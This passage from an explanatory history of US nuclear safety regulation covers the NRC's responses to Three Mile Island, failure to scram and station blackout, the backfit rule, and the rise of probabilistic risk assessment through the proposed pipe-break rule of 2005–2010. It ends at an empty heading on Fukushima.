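Many utilities objected that they had already installed fire protection approved by the NRC's staff, and asked for a rule that stated the goal and left the method to them. The NRC replied that it already had such a rule, Criterion 3 of the General Design Criteria, and that the criterion's general wording had led to repeated disputes over whether particular methods were good enough. It agreed to leave most approved features alone, but applied three parts of the new rule to every plant licensed before 1979. These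 covered the separation of shutdown equipment, emergency lighting lasting eight hours, and systems to collect oil leaking from the main coolant pumps.

Specific measures were easier to enforce, but later tests at Sandia National Laboratory indicated that one of them, 20 feet of separation, was not effective without other protection. Fire systems were also still not classed as safety-related equipment, because plants did not rely on them in any design-basis accident. The strict quality assurance rules for safety-related equipment therefore did not apply to them, as the NRC confirmed in guidance it sent to utilities in 1986, although plants still needed a quality program for fire protection.

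### Three Mile Island and the leak that looked like too much water

The Three Mile Island accident began with a fault that plant designers expected from time to time. On March 28, 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators of Unit 2, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, stopped. With less heat leaving the reactor's cooling water, the water's pressure rose and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The reactor shut down automatically. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water kept escaping through it.

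The valve was at the top of the pressurizer, a tank of water and steam that controls the system's pressure. Operators used the water level in this tank to judge how much water the whole system held. This works when the system is intact. But when steam escapes from the top of the tank, water moves up into it from below, and steam bubbles forming elsewhere in the system push more water in. The level can therefore rise while the reactor is losing water.

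Emergency pumps started automatically, as designed. The operators saw a high water level, concluded that there was too much water, and cut back the flow. They took more than two hours to find and isolate the leak. By then the top of the core had been uncovered, and more than half of the core eventually melted.

Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had faced almost the same situation on September 24, 1977. Their reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and Devanney's *A Little Background* describes the two as nearly identical. Feedwater stopped, the relief valve stuck open, the level in the pressurizer rose as the pressure fell, and the operators reduced the emergency flow. The incident had no serious consequences. Davis-Besse was still in its first gradual increase in power, so its core held much less decay heat, and the crew identified the leak after about twenty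 minutes. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, later wrote about the incident in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, a title that sums up his view of the operators at Three Mile Island.

After the Davis-Besse event, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote a memo in early 1978 urging the company to tell operators to keep the emergency water flowing until they were sure it was enough to remove the reactor's heat. The company had still not sent this instruction to its customers when the Three Mile Island accident happened a year later. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had disregarded several warnings that operators needed clear instructions for such an event. Davis-Besse had come through unharmed, so it was easy to treat the event there as a success, even though the operators' mistake would have been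 much more dangerous at full power.

The accident analyses included small leaks, and the emergency pumps at Three Mile Island could have kept the core covered if the operators had left them running. But the analyses did not account for operators misreading the leak and reducing the flow, even though a small leak gives operators time to make things worse. For years the AEC and the NRC had thought of defense in depth almost entirely as hardware.

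### What the NRC changed after Three Mile Island

*No Undue Risk* concludes that the accident exposed credible threats the old approach had missed, although it accepts that the accident was, in a limited sense, a success for that approach. The containment held, even though about half a ton of hydrogen from the damaged fuel ignited inside it some ten hours after the accident began. Radiation at the site was so low that fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident, about 5,000 miles away, later raised it to three times the level measured there in 1979.

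Although the containment at Three Mile Island held, Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *an extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979) reports that radioactive material escaped through the chimney of the auxiliary building next door. There was also much more hydrogen than the plant's control equipment could handle, because designers had sized that equipment for an accident with little fuel damage. The containment building was large and strong enough to withstand the pressure, but some other American plants had much smaller containments.

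In the early 1980s the NRC therefore required plants with the smallest containments to fill them with a gas such as nitrogen, in which hydrogen cannot burn. Plants with slightly larger containments had to control hydrogen in some other way, and the industry chose igniters that would burn it off before it reached an explosive concentration. The NRC also required changes to operator training, emergency procedures, control rooms and the backup pumps that feed the steam generators.

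In total, the NRC imposed about 120 actions per plant, according to a later NRC review, *The Near-Term Task Force Review of Insights from the Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident* (Miller, Cubbage and colleagues, 2011). The review also reports that some of the actions addressed safety in general more than any weakness seen in the earlier accident, and that the NRC later removed some of them because they had little benefit.

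The Rogovin report, a 1980 study for the NRC, had criticized "the so-called 'design basis accident' concept" and recommended more basic changes. It advised the NRC to expand the range of accidents on the list, use numerical risk analysis in design reviews, and consider requiring features that would limit the effects of a core melt. The NRC followed some of this advice but kept the existing concept for plants already operating.

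Even with better backup pumps, a single cause could disable more than one pump at once. In 1985 Davis-Besse lost its main feedwater, and both its steam-driven backup pumps sped up and shut down automatically. Steam had condensed in a long run of cold pipe, and the mixture of water and steam made both pumps unstable. The steam generators had no feedwater for 12 minutes. The plant's owner later added an electric pump, which the same fault could not disable.

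### The dispute over reactors that fail to shut down

For almost every accident on the list, engineers assumed that the control rods would go in and stop the chain reaction. They call a rapid insertion of the rods a scram. In 1969, after an event at a test reactor in Idaho indicated that a scram could fail, the ACRS asked what would happen if the rods stayed out during an ordinary disturbance. Such an event is called an anticipated transient without scram.

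Such an accident might raise the pressure in a pressurized-water reactor enough to burst the cooling pipes. In a boiling-water reactor, where the water turns to steam in the core, it could damage the core and rupture the containment.

Manufacturers and regulators disagreed about how likely the shutdown system was to fail completely. The manufacturers considered this very unlikely because the system had redundant circuit breakers and signals. The ACRS and the AEC's staff replied that a single manufacturing defect could disable identical breakers at the same time. If each of two breakers fails once in 1,000 attempts and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million attempts. If one failure in ten has a cause that also disables the other breaker, both fail about once in 10,000 attempts, a hundred times as often. Neither side had nearly enough operating experience to determine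 which assumption was right.

Regulators published studies in 1973 and 1978 calling for design changes, and the industry cited other studies against them. In June 1980 an operator at Browns Ferry Unit 3 tried to insert the control rods during a routine shutdown, and 76 of the 185 failed to go in fully. It took repeated attempts to insert them all. In February 1983 both breakers at Salem Unit 1 in New Jersey failed to open on an automatic signal during a startup, and an operator shut the reactor down by hand within about half a minute. Neither event caused damage, but the failure of identical breakers together at Salem was very close to what the ACRS had described 14 years earlier.

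The NRC issued its rule, Section 50.62, in June 1984. It relied on diversity, meaning equipment that works on a different principle or through different circuits. All pressurized-water reactors needed a separate way to trip the turbine and start the backup feedwater pumps. Those from two of the manufacturers also needed a second, different scram system. Boiling-water reactors needed, among other things, alternative circuits for inserting the rods and a way to stop the pumps that circulate water through the core, which reduces power.

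The NRC also urged plants to reduce disturbances, since each automatic scram is another chance for the scram system to fail. *No Undue Risk* credits the drop in scrams since the 1980s with making the accident about ten times less likely. Miller and colleagues note, however, that the NRC did not add the failure to scram to the list of design-basis events.

### Station blackout and the hours a plant must cope

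Before 1988, no rule explicitly required a plant to survive the loss of all AC power. The single-failure criterion did not require designers to assume so many failures at once. Some early plants still had equipment that would help, such as the steam-driven pump at Yankee Rowe in Massachusetts, which had about a day's supply of water.

In 1975 the NRC's Reactor Safety Study, an early estimate of accident frequencies, identified blackout as an important part of the total risk. A few brief blackouts then occurred at operating plants. Robert Pollard, an NRC employee, resigned in 1976 and told Congress that the agency was leaving blackout and other known problems unresolved. The following year, Congress directed the NRC to keep a plan for resolving such problems. The NRC issued the blackout rule in 1988.

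Research during that time showed that both the grid and the emergency generators were less reliable than the NRC had assumed. Plants lost off-site power about once every ten years, and in 90% of cases it came back within three hours. The NRC's guidance set a goal of no more than one failed start in 20 attempts for a diesel generator. At those rates, a plant with two independent generators, either of which is enough, would have a blackout about once in 4,000 years. A hundred such plants would have one about every 40 years, or more often if the generators shared a weakness.

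Section 50.63, the 1988 rule, required each plant to withstand a blackout for a specified period and recover from it. This coping time depended on how many emergency generators the plant had, how reliable they were, how often the site was likely to lose the grid, and how long the grid would probably take to return. The NRC's guide used these factors to set periods of 2 to 16 hours, and most plants had 4 or 8. The utility then had to show by analysis that the plant could keep the core cool for that long. Many plants added larger batteries, more stored water or another source of AC power.

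A 2003 NRC analysis concluded that the rule had reduced risk more than expected, with the largest improvements generally at the plants that had been most vulnerable. The rule suited the blackouts on record, but it assumed that someone would restore power within hours, which might not hold if one event wrecked both the power lines and the generators and blocked the roads to the plant. Blackout stayed off the design-basis list, and the equipment installed for it was exempt from the main quality assurance requirements.

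### Adequate protection and the backfit rule

The NRC treated these additions differently from the original list partly for legal reasons. The Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to ensure that a plant gives adequate protection to public health and safety. The NRC's *Foundation for the Adequacy of the Licensing Bases* (1991) explains that adequate protection does not mean zero risk. The NRC can therefore also require improvements beyond this legal minimum, but it has to consider their cost.

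The question matters most for a backfit, a new requirement for a plant that already has its license. The AEC had ordered backfits freely. By 1976 the small Humboldt Bay plant in California, which started up in 1962, had faced 22 upgrades for problems common to several plants and another 42 for problems specific to its own design. Utilities complained that many backfits were expensive and did little for safety.

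In 1985 the NRC tightened its backfit rule, Section 50.109. Before imposing a new requirement, the staff had to show that it would substantially increase protection and that the increase justified the cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists challenged the rule, and in 1987 a federal appeals court struck it down because its wording could have allowed the NRC to consider cost even when deciding what adequate protection required. The NRC reissued the rule in 1988 with explicit exceptions. The cost test does not apply if a plant needs the change to comply with existing rules, if the change is necessary for adequate protection, or if the NRC is redefining what counts as adequate.

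Miller and colleagues write that the NRC generally equated the design-basis list with adequate protection and regarded anything beyond the list as a safety enhancement. A measure against a beyond-design-basis accident therefore usually had to pass the cost test. If an accident would cost $10 billion and has a chance of one in 100,000 per year, a measure that prevents it at a plant with 30 years left to run is worth about $3 million before discounting. If the true chance is ten times higher, the measure is worth $30 million. A low estimate of an accident's likelihood could keep it off the list and later rule out protection against it.

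There is a reasonable case for this test, since money and engineers' time are limited and some of the changes made after Three Mile Island were of little use. Without it, each accident could lead to a long list of requirements with no sense of which ones mattered. But the test works best when analysts can estimate an accident's frequency well, which is not possible for most accidents outside the list.

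### Severe accidents and voluntary measures

In its policy statement on severe accidents, also from 1985, the NRC applied the same thinking to core melts. It declared that existing plants needed no further regulatory action unless significant new information raised doubts about their safety. The NRC still asked utilities to check individual plants for particular weaknesses, first to events starting inside the plant and later to external ones such as earthquakes and storms.

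After the first round of these studies, utilities identified and chose to make more than 500 improvements. In the second round, more than 90% of them proposed changes, including stronger supports against earthquakes and better fire barriers. Most did not calculate how much safer the changes made their plants, but those that did reported a lower risk of core damage. The results are good evidence that voluntary programs can work. They also show that many worthwhile improvements could still be made at plants that already met the rules.

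The NRC encouraged utilities to write severe accident management guidelines, but these too were voluntary. Normal emergency procedures aim to prevent core damage, while these guidelines help staff decide what to do after it has begun, such as whether to flood the core or release pressure from the containment. Vents to relieve pressure in one common type of boiling-water reactor containment also began as an industry initiative.

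Miller and colleagues wrote in 2011 that NRC inspectors paid little attention to companies' voluntary measures because there was no requirement to inspect against, and they called the whole arrangement a "patchwork". The NRC was stricter with new designs. Applicants had to carry out a risk assessment and describe the features that would prevent or limit a severe accident, and the NRC wrote those features into the rule approving each design. An older plant could therefore legally operate without protection that a new one had to have.

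### The 2002 order and the loss of large areas

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC had to consider damage that did not follow from any accident in its analyses. In February 2002 it ordered plants to take security measures. Section B.5.b of the order required strategies for maintaining or restoring cooling of the core, the containment and the used fuel pool after a fire or explosion had destroyed a large area of the plant. In 2009 the NRC made this requirement a permanent rule, Section 50.54(hh)(2).

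The NRC assumed that a large part of the plant had been lost and asked how the staff would cool the fuel with what remained. Unlike the usual approach, this one did not specify an initiating event or a sequence of failures. Utilities did not have to agree with the regulator on how likely such a loss was. They responded with written guidelines for extensive damage and equipment to carry them out.

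The NRC also took the unusual legal step of imposing the strategies as necessary for adequate protection, which exempted them from the cost test. It had learned something new about what could happen and in effect raised the legal minimum. According to Miller and colleagues, no immediate threat to a particular plant had prompted the change. The NRC could have done the same for severe accidents after Three Mile Island, but it had mostly treated protection against them as an optional improvement.

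Planning for a damaged plant without specifying the cause makes the strategies useful in many situations, including a station blackout. It also makes them harder to test, because no calculated temperature or flow rate can show that a strategy is good enough for every kind of damage. The NRC set no specific quality standards for the equipment and did not require plants to protect it from extreme floods and earthquakes, or to keep enough of it for accidents at several reactors at once.

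## Probabilistic risk assessment enters regulation, 1967–2010

F. R. Farmer, the British critic of the line between credible and incredible accidents, made his case at a 1967 meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency. *Reactor Safety*, a set of lecture slides from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), summarizes it. A single fault, such as a broken cooling pipe, can end in many ways. The plant may shut down and cool normally, or the cooling may start late, work only partly or fail altogether. These outcomes range gradually from likely and harmless to rare and disastrous, so any dividing line between them is arbitrary. If a regulator draws the line at a one-in-a-million chance per year, designers must protect the plant against an accident just above it and may ignore one just below it, although nobody can estimate the frequencies precisely enough to tell the two apart.

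Farmer wanted regulators to consider "a spectrum of events with associated probabilities" (quoted in Wellock). He proposed a graph that plotted each accident by its size, in curies of iodine-131 released, and its estimated frequency. A sloping line showed the highest frequency he would accept for each size. Griesmeyer and Okrent report in *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria* that the line had a slope of −1.5 on logarithmic scales, so a release ten times as large had to be about 32 times as rare. Farmer therefore demanded more protection against large accidents than a limit on the average release would have required. Later British papers changed the slope to −1, so a release ten times as large had to be only ten times as rare.

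Farmer's line limited each accident separately, but not their combined risk to the public. In a letter to a journal, Okrent (1975) expressed the total as the expected release per year, which is the sum over all accidents of frequency multiplied by size. Fifty accidents just below the line could add up to a large total, and an analyst could bring an accident under the line by splitting it into several narrower ones. Farmer expected only a few accidents to come near the line, and he also set an overall target of fewer than 0.01 premature deaths per reactor-year. Nourbakhsh reports in *Dealing with Beyond-Design-Basis Accidents in Nuclear Safety Decisions* that when the NRC considered a similar curve for new reactors in 2007, the ACRS advised that a curve summing all the sequences would limit risk better.

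The more immediate difficulty was that nobody could calculate the frequencies reliably. General Electric had tried in 1953 at the Hanford weapons site in Washington State, where its statistics director proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, estimating the probability of each, and combining the estimates. The effort stalled within eight months, according to *WASH-1400*, an NRC history (Bartel, 2016). The staff could not think of every path to failure, and the statisticians and engineers knew too little about each other's fields.

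In the mid-1960s an AEC contractor estimated the chance of a catastrophic accident at between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per reactor per year. The estimate was too low, which the AEC attributed to the difficulty of estimating common-cause failures.

### Event trees and fault trees

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) identifies what can go wrong and estimates how likely it is and what the consequences would be. Analysts use two kinds of diagram, one of which is the event tree. It starts with an initiating event and branches at each safety system, according to whether the system works. Each route through the tree is an accident sequence.

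A fault tree works backward from the failure of one system to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Engineers had used fault trees in the Minuteman missile program. An analyst with good failure records for pumps and valves can estimate how often a system will fail, even if no such system has ever failed.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two are used together. Suppose a pipe develops a small leak once in 1,000 reactor-years. Either of two identical pumps can inject enough water. When their tank runs low, the operators must switch the pumps to draw water from the containment floor.

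The fault tree for one pump contains three causes of failure. The pump fails to start in 0.5% of attempts, its valve stays shut in 0.3%, and its power supply fails in 0.2%. Any one of these stops the flow, so the analyst adds them and gets about 1%. Injection fails only if both pumps fail. If the failures are independent, the analyst multiplies 1% by 1% and gets one in 10,000. Suppose also that the operators fail to make the switch once in 1,000 attempts.

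Suppose that one pump failure in ten has a cause that also disables the other pump, such as a technician who adjusts both wrongly. Shared causes alone then make injection fail once in 1,000 attempts. With independent failures included, injection fails about 11 times as often as before.

| Accident sequence | Per million reactor-years, independent failures | Per million reactor-years, with a common cause |
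|---|---|---|
| Leak occurs, injection fails | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Leak occurs, injection works, switch fails | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All core damage from this leak | 1.1 | 2.1 |

The total has only about doubled, but the best remedy has changed. In the first calculation, failed injection is a minor problem, and better training for the switch would help most. In the second, the two problems are about equally important. A third identical pump would make injection failures 100 times rarer if failures were independent. If the common cause disabled all three pumps, the third pump would make injection failures only about 7% rarer, and a pump of a different design would be a better purchase.

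A full PRA contains thousands of such sequences. The sum of their frequencies is the core damage frequency, the estimated number of core-damaging accidents per reactor-year. To estimate harm to the public, analysts then calculate how much radioactive material would escape, where the wind would carry it and how many people would be in its path.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The first study to do all of this for American plants began with a senator's request. In 1970 Mike Gravel of Alaska asked the AEC for Brookhaven's unpublished reexamination of WASH-740. The agency refused to release it but promised a new study that would estimate the likelihood of accidents as well as their consequences. In 1972 it recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to direct the work. According to Bartel, Rasmussen warned at the start that the data might be too limited for accurate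 results.

Rasmussen's team of 60 people, about ten of them AEC employees, spent three years and about $4 million on the work. They analyzed two plants in detail, a pressurized-water reactor at Surry in Virginia and a boiling-water reactor at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. The NRC published the results in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400.

The team estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. With the 100 reactors they expected by 1980, this meant a one-in-200 chance of a core melt each year. They concluded that the most likely core melt would kill nobody outside the plant and do less than $1 million of damage there. They put the chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people soon afterward at one in 100 million per reactor-year. By these estimates, core melts were more likely than most specialists had assumed, but usually much less harmful.

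The ranking of accidents affected later regulation more than the totals did. The large pipe break, around which the AEC had built its emergency cooling rules, contributed less to the risk than expected. Small leaks contributed more, as did transients (disturbances such as a loss of off-site power that require the reactor to shut down) when further failures followed. This makes sense because a small leak or a power failure happens much more often than a complete break of the largest pipe.

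The *Reactor Safety Study* was less convincing in its treatment of common causes. Appendix IV used a bounding technique, which calculated one probability assuming that failures were fully independent and another assuming that they always occurred together, then took the geometric mean of the two. For the pumps in the example above, the bounds are one in 10,000 and one in 100, so the estimate would be one in 1,000. This is a reasonable way to avoid an absurdly low estimate, but it is a poor substitute for data.

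Most readers saw only the executive summary, which compared reactor accidents with more familiar dangers. According to its charts, which counted only early deaths, 100 plants were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite was. Elsewhere in the summary, the team estimated that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year would cause 170 additional cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. That could mean several thousand cases. The increase would be hard to detect against the 17,000 cancers that would normally occur each year among the people exposed, but it was large enough that a comparison with plane crashes should have included it.

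### The Lewis review and the change after Three Mile Island

Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, held hearings on the study in 1977 and asked for a new summary written by independent experts. The NRC instead appointed seven experts, led by the physicist Harold Lewis of the University of California, Santa Barbara, to review the whole study. They reported in September 1978.

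The Lewis group strongly supported the method and urged the NRC to use PRA more widely. It praised the study for making the subject more rational and for showing how to calculate risk where data existed, but it was much harsher about the results. Its members thought Rasmussen's team had relied on a doubtful weather model and optimistic evacuation plans, and had dealt poorly with earthquakes, fires and human error. The team had also considered only reactors running at full power. Rasmussen's team had stated that its probabilities might be five times too high or too low, but the reviewers believed the real uncertainty was much larger. They also criticized the executive summary for claiming more than the main report could support.

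In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the Reactor Safety Study's executive summary, called the original peer review inadequate, and warned against using the study's absolute risk figures uncritically. It still considered the study a source of important insights. Newspapers reported the decision as a rejection of the whole study, and Bartel's account suggests that PRA's reputation suffered as a result.

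The accident at Three Mile Island two months later largely restored the study's credibility. NRC's short history *The Reactor Safety Study* describes the study as "rescued by a major reactor accident". The accident began with a transient and a small leak, which supported Rasmussen's ranking, but his team had not predicted how it would happen. They had analyzed a plant from a different manufacturer and had not included a sequence in which operators misread an instrument and cut back the emergency water.

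The NRC then paid for research on the weak points that the Lewis group had identified, including earthquakes, fires and human reliability. German researchers carried out a similar study of the Biblis plant and reached similar results. In 1990 the NRC published NUREG-1150, an assessment of five American plants based on 15 more years of operation and research. Its risk estimates were lower than those from 1975.

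### The 1986 safety goals

Regulators can make only limited use of a calculated risk until they decide how much risk is too much. British engineers had proposed several numerical limits, usually based on comparisons with dangers that people already faced. At the same 1967 meeting as Farmer, two engineers from Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board suggested that an added risk would be acceptable if it was smaller than the existing differences in death rates between parts of the United Kingdom. Griesmeyer and Okrent point out that such comparisons rely on the assumption that people understood and accepted the older risks, when many may have had no choice.

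In an August 1986 policy statement, the NRC declared that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to the lives and health of their neighbors, which it defined as no more than 0.1 percent of the risk that people already faced from other causes. It applied this limit separately to prompt deaths and cancer deaths.

| | Prompt death | Death from cancer |
|---|---|---|
| People considered | Average person within 1 mile | Average person within 10 miles |
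| Existing risk per year | About 1 in 2,000 | About 1 in 500 |
| One-tenth of one percent of it | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 500,000 |

The figures for existing risks came from national statistics. The *Reactor Safety Study*, for example, had put the yearly chance of dying in any kind of accident at one in 1,600, and one-thousandth of that would give a limit of one in 1.6 million. The choice of one-thousandth was a policy judgment about what people living near a plant would find negligible.

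Checking a plant against these goals requires a long chain of estimates, ending with the weather and the speed of evacuation. The NRC therefore adopted a simpler substitute, or surrogate, of no more than one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years. A plant at that limit meets the cancer goal if the accident gives an average person within ten miles less than a 2% chance of fatal cancer, since 2% of one in 10,000 is one in 500,000. For prompt deaths, analysts use a second surrogate of one large, early release in 100,000 reactor-years. A plant at that limit meets the goal if such a release would kill fewer than 5% of the people within a mile.

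If 100 reactors all just met the surrogate, the country could expect one damaged core per century. The NRC used the goals mainly to judge whether its rules as a whole were strict enough. They were not legal limits for individual plants, and adequate protection remained a separate question.

### Using risk estimates to change a license

By the 1990s most plants had their own risk assessments, many of them prepared for the plant-by-plant studies the NRC had requested after its 1985 policy on severe accidents. In an August 1995 policy statement, the NRC said it would use PRA more in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed. PRA would complement the existing approach and support defense in depth.

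The NRC later called this approach risk-informed. A white paper that the commissioners approved in 1999 uses the term for decisions that combine risk estimates with other considerations, such as engineering judgment and safety margins, so that companies and inspectors concentrate on what matters most for public safety. The NRC deliberately avoided the term "risk-based", which would mean deciding by the calculated number alone. Under the risk-informed approach, it can refuse a plant's request even if the plant meets the numerical limit.

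Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC issued in 1998, shows how this works when an owner wants to change the terms of a plant's license. The owner must show that the change complies with the regulations (or request an exemption), preserves defense in depth and adequate safety margins, and adds only a little risk. The owner must also monitor the results. The guide gives limits for the added risk:

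| Increase in core damage frequency per reactor-year | Usual treatment |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | NRC considers the request, generally without requiring a figure for the plant's total |
| From 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | NRC considers it if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | NRC does not normally consider it |

The corresponding limits for large early releases are ten times lower. Suppose a plant has a core damage frequency of 5 in 100,000, and its owner asks for more time to repair a diesel generator while the reactor is running. If the extra time raises the frequency by 2 in a million, the request meets the limits. But if the owner's model leaves out fires, which would add 6 in 100,000, the true total is above one in 10,000 and the same request would not normally qualify. An omission from the model can therefore affect the decision even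 when it is unrelated to diesel generators.

### Performance-based rules and the Maintenance Rule

A performance-based rule sets a measurable or calculable result and lets the owner decide how to achieve it. The 1999 white paper adds that a plant should have enough margin to miss the target without immediate danger. Without that margin, an accident would be the regulator's first evidence that a method did not work.

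A rule can be risk-informed without being performance-based. For example, a regulator might use PRA to identify blackout as a serious risk and then require every plant to buy a particular model of generator, leaving owners no choice of method.

The Maintenance Rule, Section 50.65 of the NRC's regulations, is the standard example of a performance-based rule. The NRC issued it in 1991, and it took effect in 1996. Plant owners set goals for their equipment, such as a maximum number of failures or hours out of service, and compare its performance with those goals, but the rule does not set a schedule for greasing pumps or replacing seals. If a pump misses its goal, the owner must take corrective action. Owners can skip this monitoring for equipment that preventive maintenance already keeps in good condition, but they must review the program at least every two years.

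The rule covers safety-related equipment and also equipment that the design-basis list would leave out, if operators would use it in emergency procedures or its failure could shut down the reactor or disable a safety system. A later amendment requires owners to assess and manage the added risk before they take equipment out of service for maintenance.

This approach works well for pumps and valves because they run or are tested often enough for a poor record to show up. It is much less suited to a flood barrier, which may face one serious flood in its life. If water has never reached the barrier, fifty years without a leak is little evidence of how it will perform.

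### The case for using risk estimates

The argument for PRA starts from the claim that accidents differ enormously in likelihood and that engineers are bad at ranking them by intuition. The *Reactor Safety Study* provided good evidence for this when it ranked small leaks above the large pipe break. Saul Levine, the study's staff director, compared its results with the regulations of 1975 and found some rules too strict and others inadequate.

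Another premise is that PRA reveals weaknesses that the design-basis method cannot. As Nourbakhsh explains, a PRA covers all the combinations of success and failure in its model, including those of ordinary equipment. This is how analysts recognized the importance of station blackout. The hundreds of improvements that owners made after studying their own plants also support this premise.

PRA can also show how serious a discovered fault is. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* accepts this, even though its publisher, the Union of Concerned Scientists, has often criticized the NRC. If inspectors find that one of the two pumps in the earlier example has been broken for months, injection depended during that time on a single pump that fails 1% of the time, and the frequency of the first sequence was 10 per million reactor-years instead of 1.1. A rule that only distinguishes compliance from violation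 would not show this increase.

The last premise, that resources spent on a negligible danger are not available for a serious one, also underlies the backfit rule's cost test. A *Book Review* of Wellock's history *Safe Enough?* quotes David Okrent, a former ACRS member, making the same point: "If you're not [pursuing safety] cost-effectively, you're killing people." If all three premises hold, a regulator should use PRA to relax rules that barely improve safety as well as to add rules that would improve it substantially.

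Different uses of probabilistic risk assessment require different levels of accuracy. To find a weakness, an analyst only has to identify an accident sequence that nobody had considered, and a rough estimate is enough to show that it deserves attention. Ranking risks requires more accuracy, although errors that affect every estimate in the same direction may cancel out. Removing a requirement because the risk is below one in a million requires the most accuracy, and critics have concentrated on this use.

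### What the models leave out

The most fundamental objection is that a PRA counts only the accidents that analysts thought of. Rasmussen's team acknowledged that they could not prove their list complete, but replied that a large release requires melted fuel, and that fuel melts only if the reactor produces more heat than the cooling can remove. Analysts can therefore work backward from the few ways cooling might fail, instead of trying to imagine every possible accident. Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis group, said decades later that the team had missed no important sequences and that its frequencies were "more or less right".

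This reply is stronger for types of accident than for their frequencies. The 1975 event trees included a branch for failed emergency cooling after a small leak, but they left out the possibility that operators would cause the failure by cutting back working pumps. When a cause is missing from a fault tree, the accident still appears in the results, but its estimated frequency is too low. Fire is a similar case. Rasmussen's team published their draft in August 1974, seven months before the Browns Ferry fire, and added an appendix with an estimate for such a fire to the final version. Nourbakhsh notes that decades later there was still no accepted way to include some influences on safety in the models, such as how well a company runs its plant.

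Another problem is the scarcity of data. When Rasmussen's team wrote their report, American commercial reactors of the types they studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. That record was too short to test an estimate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years. Even if cores melted once in 100 reactor-years on average, there would be about a 13% chance of seeing none in 200. Analysts can draw on thousands of pump tests, but for extreme floods and earthquakes they must extrapolate from short records. In an essay published by the National Academies, the physicist Alvin Weinberg argued that events whose probability is highly uncertain fall outside ordinary science, in what he called "trans-science".

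Failure rates are also a poor measure of faults that were present from the start. In another report, subtitled *Failing the Grade*, the Union of Concerned Scientists counted safety problems that plants had reported to the NRC and attributed to errors in design, construction, installation and fabrication. A pump may have an excellent test record and still be too small for an accident, because routine tests seldom reproduce accident conditions.

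Human actions are harder to model than equipment failures. Analysts can estimate how often trained operators forget a step in a procedure, but they have much more difficulty listing the wrong actions operators might take for what seem like good reasons, as at Three Mile Island. Operators may also do better than a model predicts, as their improvising at Browns Ferry showed.

Finally, PRA gives plant owners more discretion. An inspector can measure 20 feet between two cables, but cannot easily check thousands of failure rates and assumptions in a model that the owner built. Nourbakhsh points out that the NRC's risk-informed changes to its reactor regulations were voluntary alternatives to the existing rules, so an owner can adopt a change where it saves money and otherwise keep the old rule. This gives the NRC a reason to check favorable risk estimates carefully, although it doesn't make them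 wrong.

The usual answer to these objections is to keep defense in depth for whatever the models omit. The ACRS likewise argued in a May 1999 letter that defense in depth can provide assurance where analysis is poor or its results are very uncertain. A Canadian proposal of 1978 had applied the same idea numerically. Applicants could not claim that their emergency systems would fail less than once in 1,000 times, however reliable the systems appeared. The limit allowed for unknown causes of failure and prevented applicants from justifying a design by claiming near-perfect equipment.

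Defense in depth has no obvious stopping point, however, because there is always another possible omission to guard against with another layer. The ACRS therefore also wanted limits on its use, tied to the uncertainty in the risk estimates. That principle is sensible, but the most important uncertainty, about what the analysts have missed, is also the hardest to measure.

### The large pipe break as a test

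The NRC's longest attempt to remove an event from the full design basis on grounds of risk concerned the most famous one, the double-ended break of the largest cooling pipe. In 1988 the agency had allowed owners to replace the pessimistic calculations of Appendix K with realistic ones, provided that they accounted for the remaining uncertainty. In November 2005 it proposed a new section, 50.46a, that would have changed which breaks had to meet the full design-basis requirements.

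The proposal divided pipe breaks at a "transition break size". For a pressurized-water reactor, this was roughly the size of the largest pipe attached to the main cooling pipes, which are more than twice as wide. Smaller breaks would stay under the existing rules. For larger ones, the owner would still have to show that the plant could cool the core, but under easier assumptions. The owner could assume that off-site power remained available and that no additional component failed, and could rely on equipment that was not safety-related.

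No main cooling pipe at a commercial plant had ever broken completely, so the NRC could not calculate the frequency of such breaks from experience. It asked a panel of experts for estimates and chose a transition size with the aim that larger breaks would occur less often than about once in 100,000 reactor-years.

Supporters could point to a direct gain in safety. Because analysts assumed that a large break coincided with a loss of off-site power, diesel generators had to start and take up load within seconds, which put stress on the engines. With a slower start, the generators might be more reliable in an ordinary loss of off-site power, which is far more likely than a large break. Some owners could also run their reactors at higher power once the large break no longer set the limit, but that would use up some of the safety margin and leave more decay heat to remove after any shutdown.

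The disagreement was over how far to trust a very low frequency estimate for an event that had never happened. Pipes with known kinds of cracking usually give warning by leaking before they break. But in 2002 workers at Davis-Besse had found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor vessel lid, leaving only a thin inner liner to hold the pressure. The liner held, so there was no loss-of-coolant accident. The damage still showed that a strong component can deteriorate unnoticed for years, and that the reliability of a frequency estimate depends on the quality of the inspections and maintenance assumed in it.

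In 2006 the ACRS advised the NRC not to issue the rule as written and asked for stronger defense in depth against breaks above the transition size. Its members accepted that such breaks were rare but wanted more assurance that a plant could cope if the estimate was wrong. The NRC published a revised proposal in 2009, and its staff sent the commissioners a final draft in December 2010. The commissioners had not adopted it when the tsunami struck Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, and the staff later withdrew the draft.

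## Fukushima Daiichi: how the tsunami exceeded the design basis

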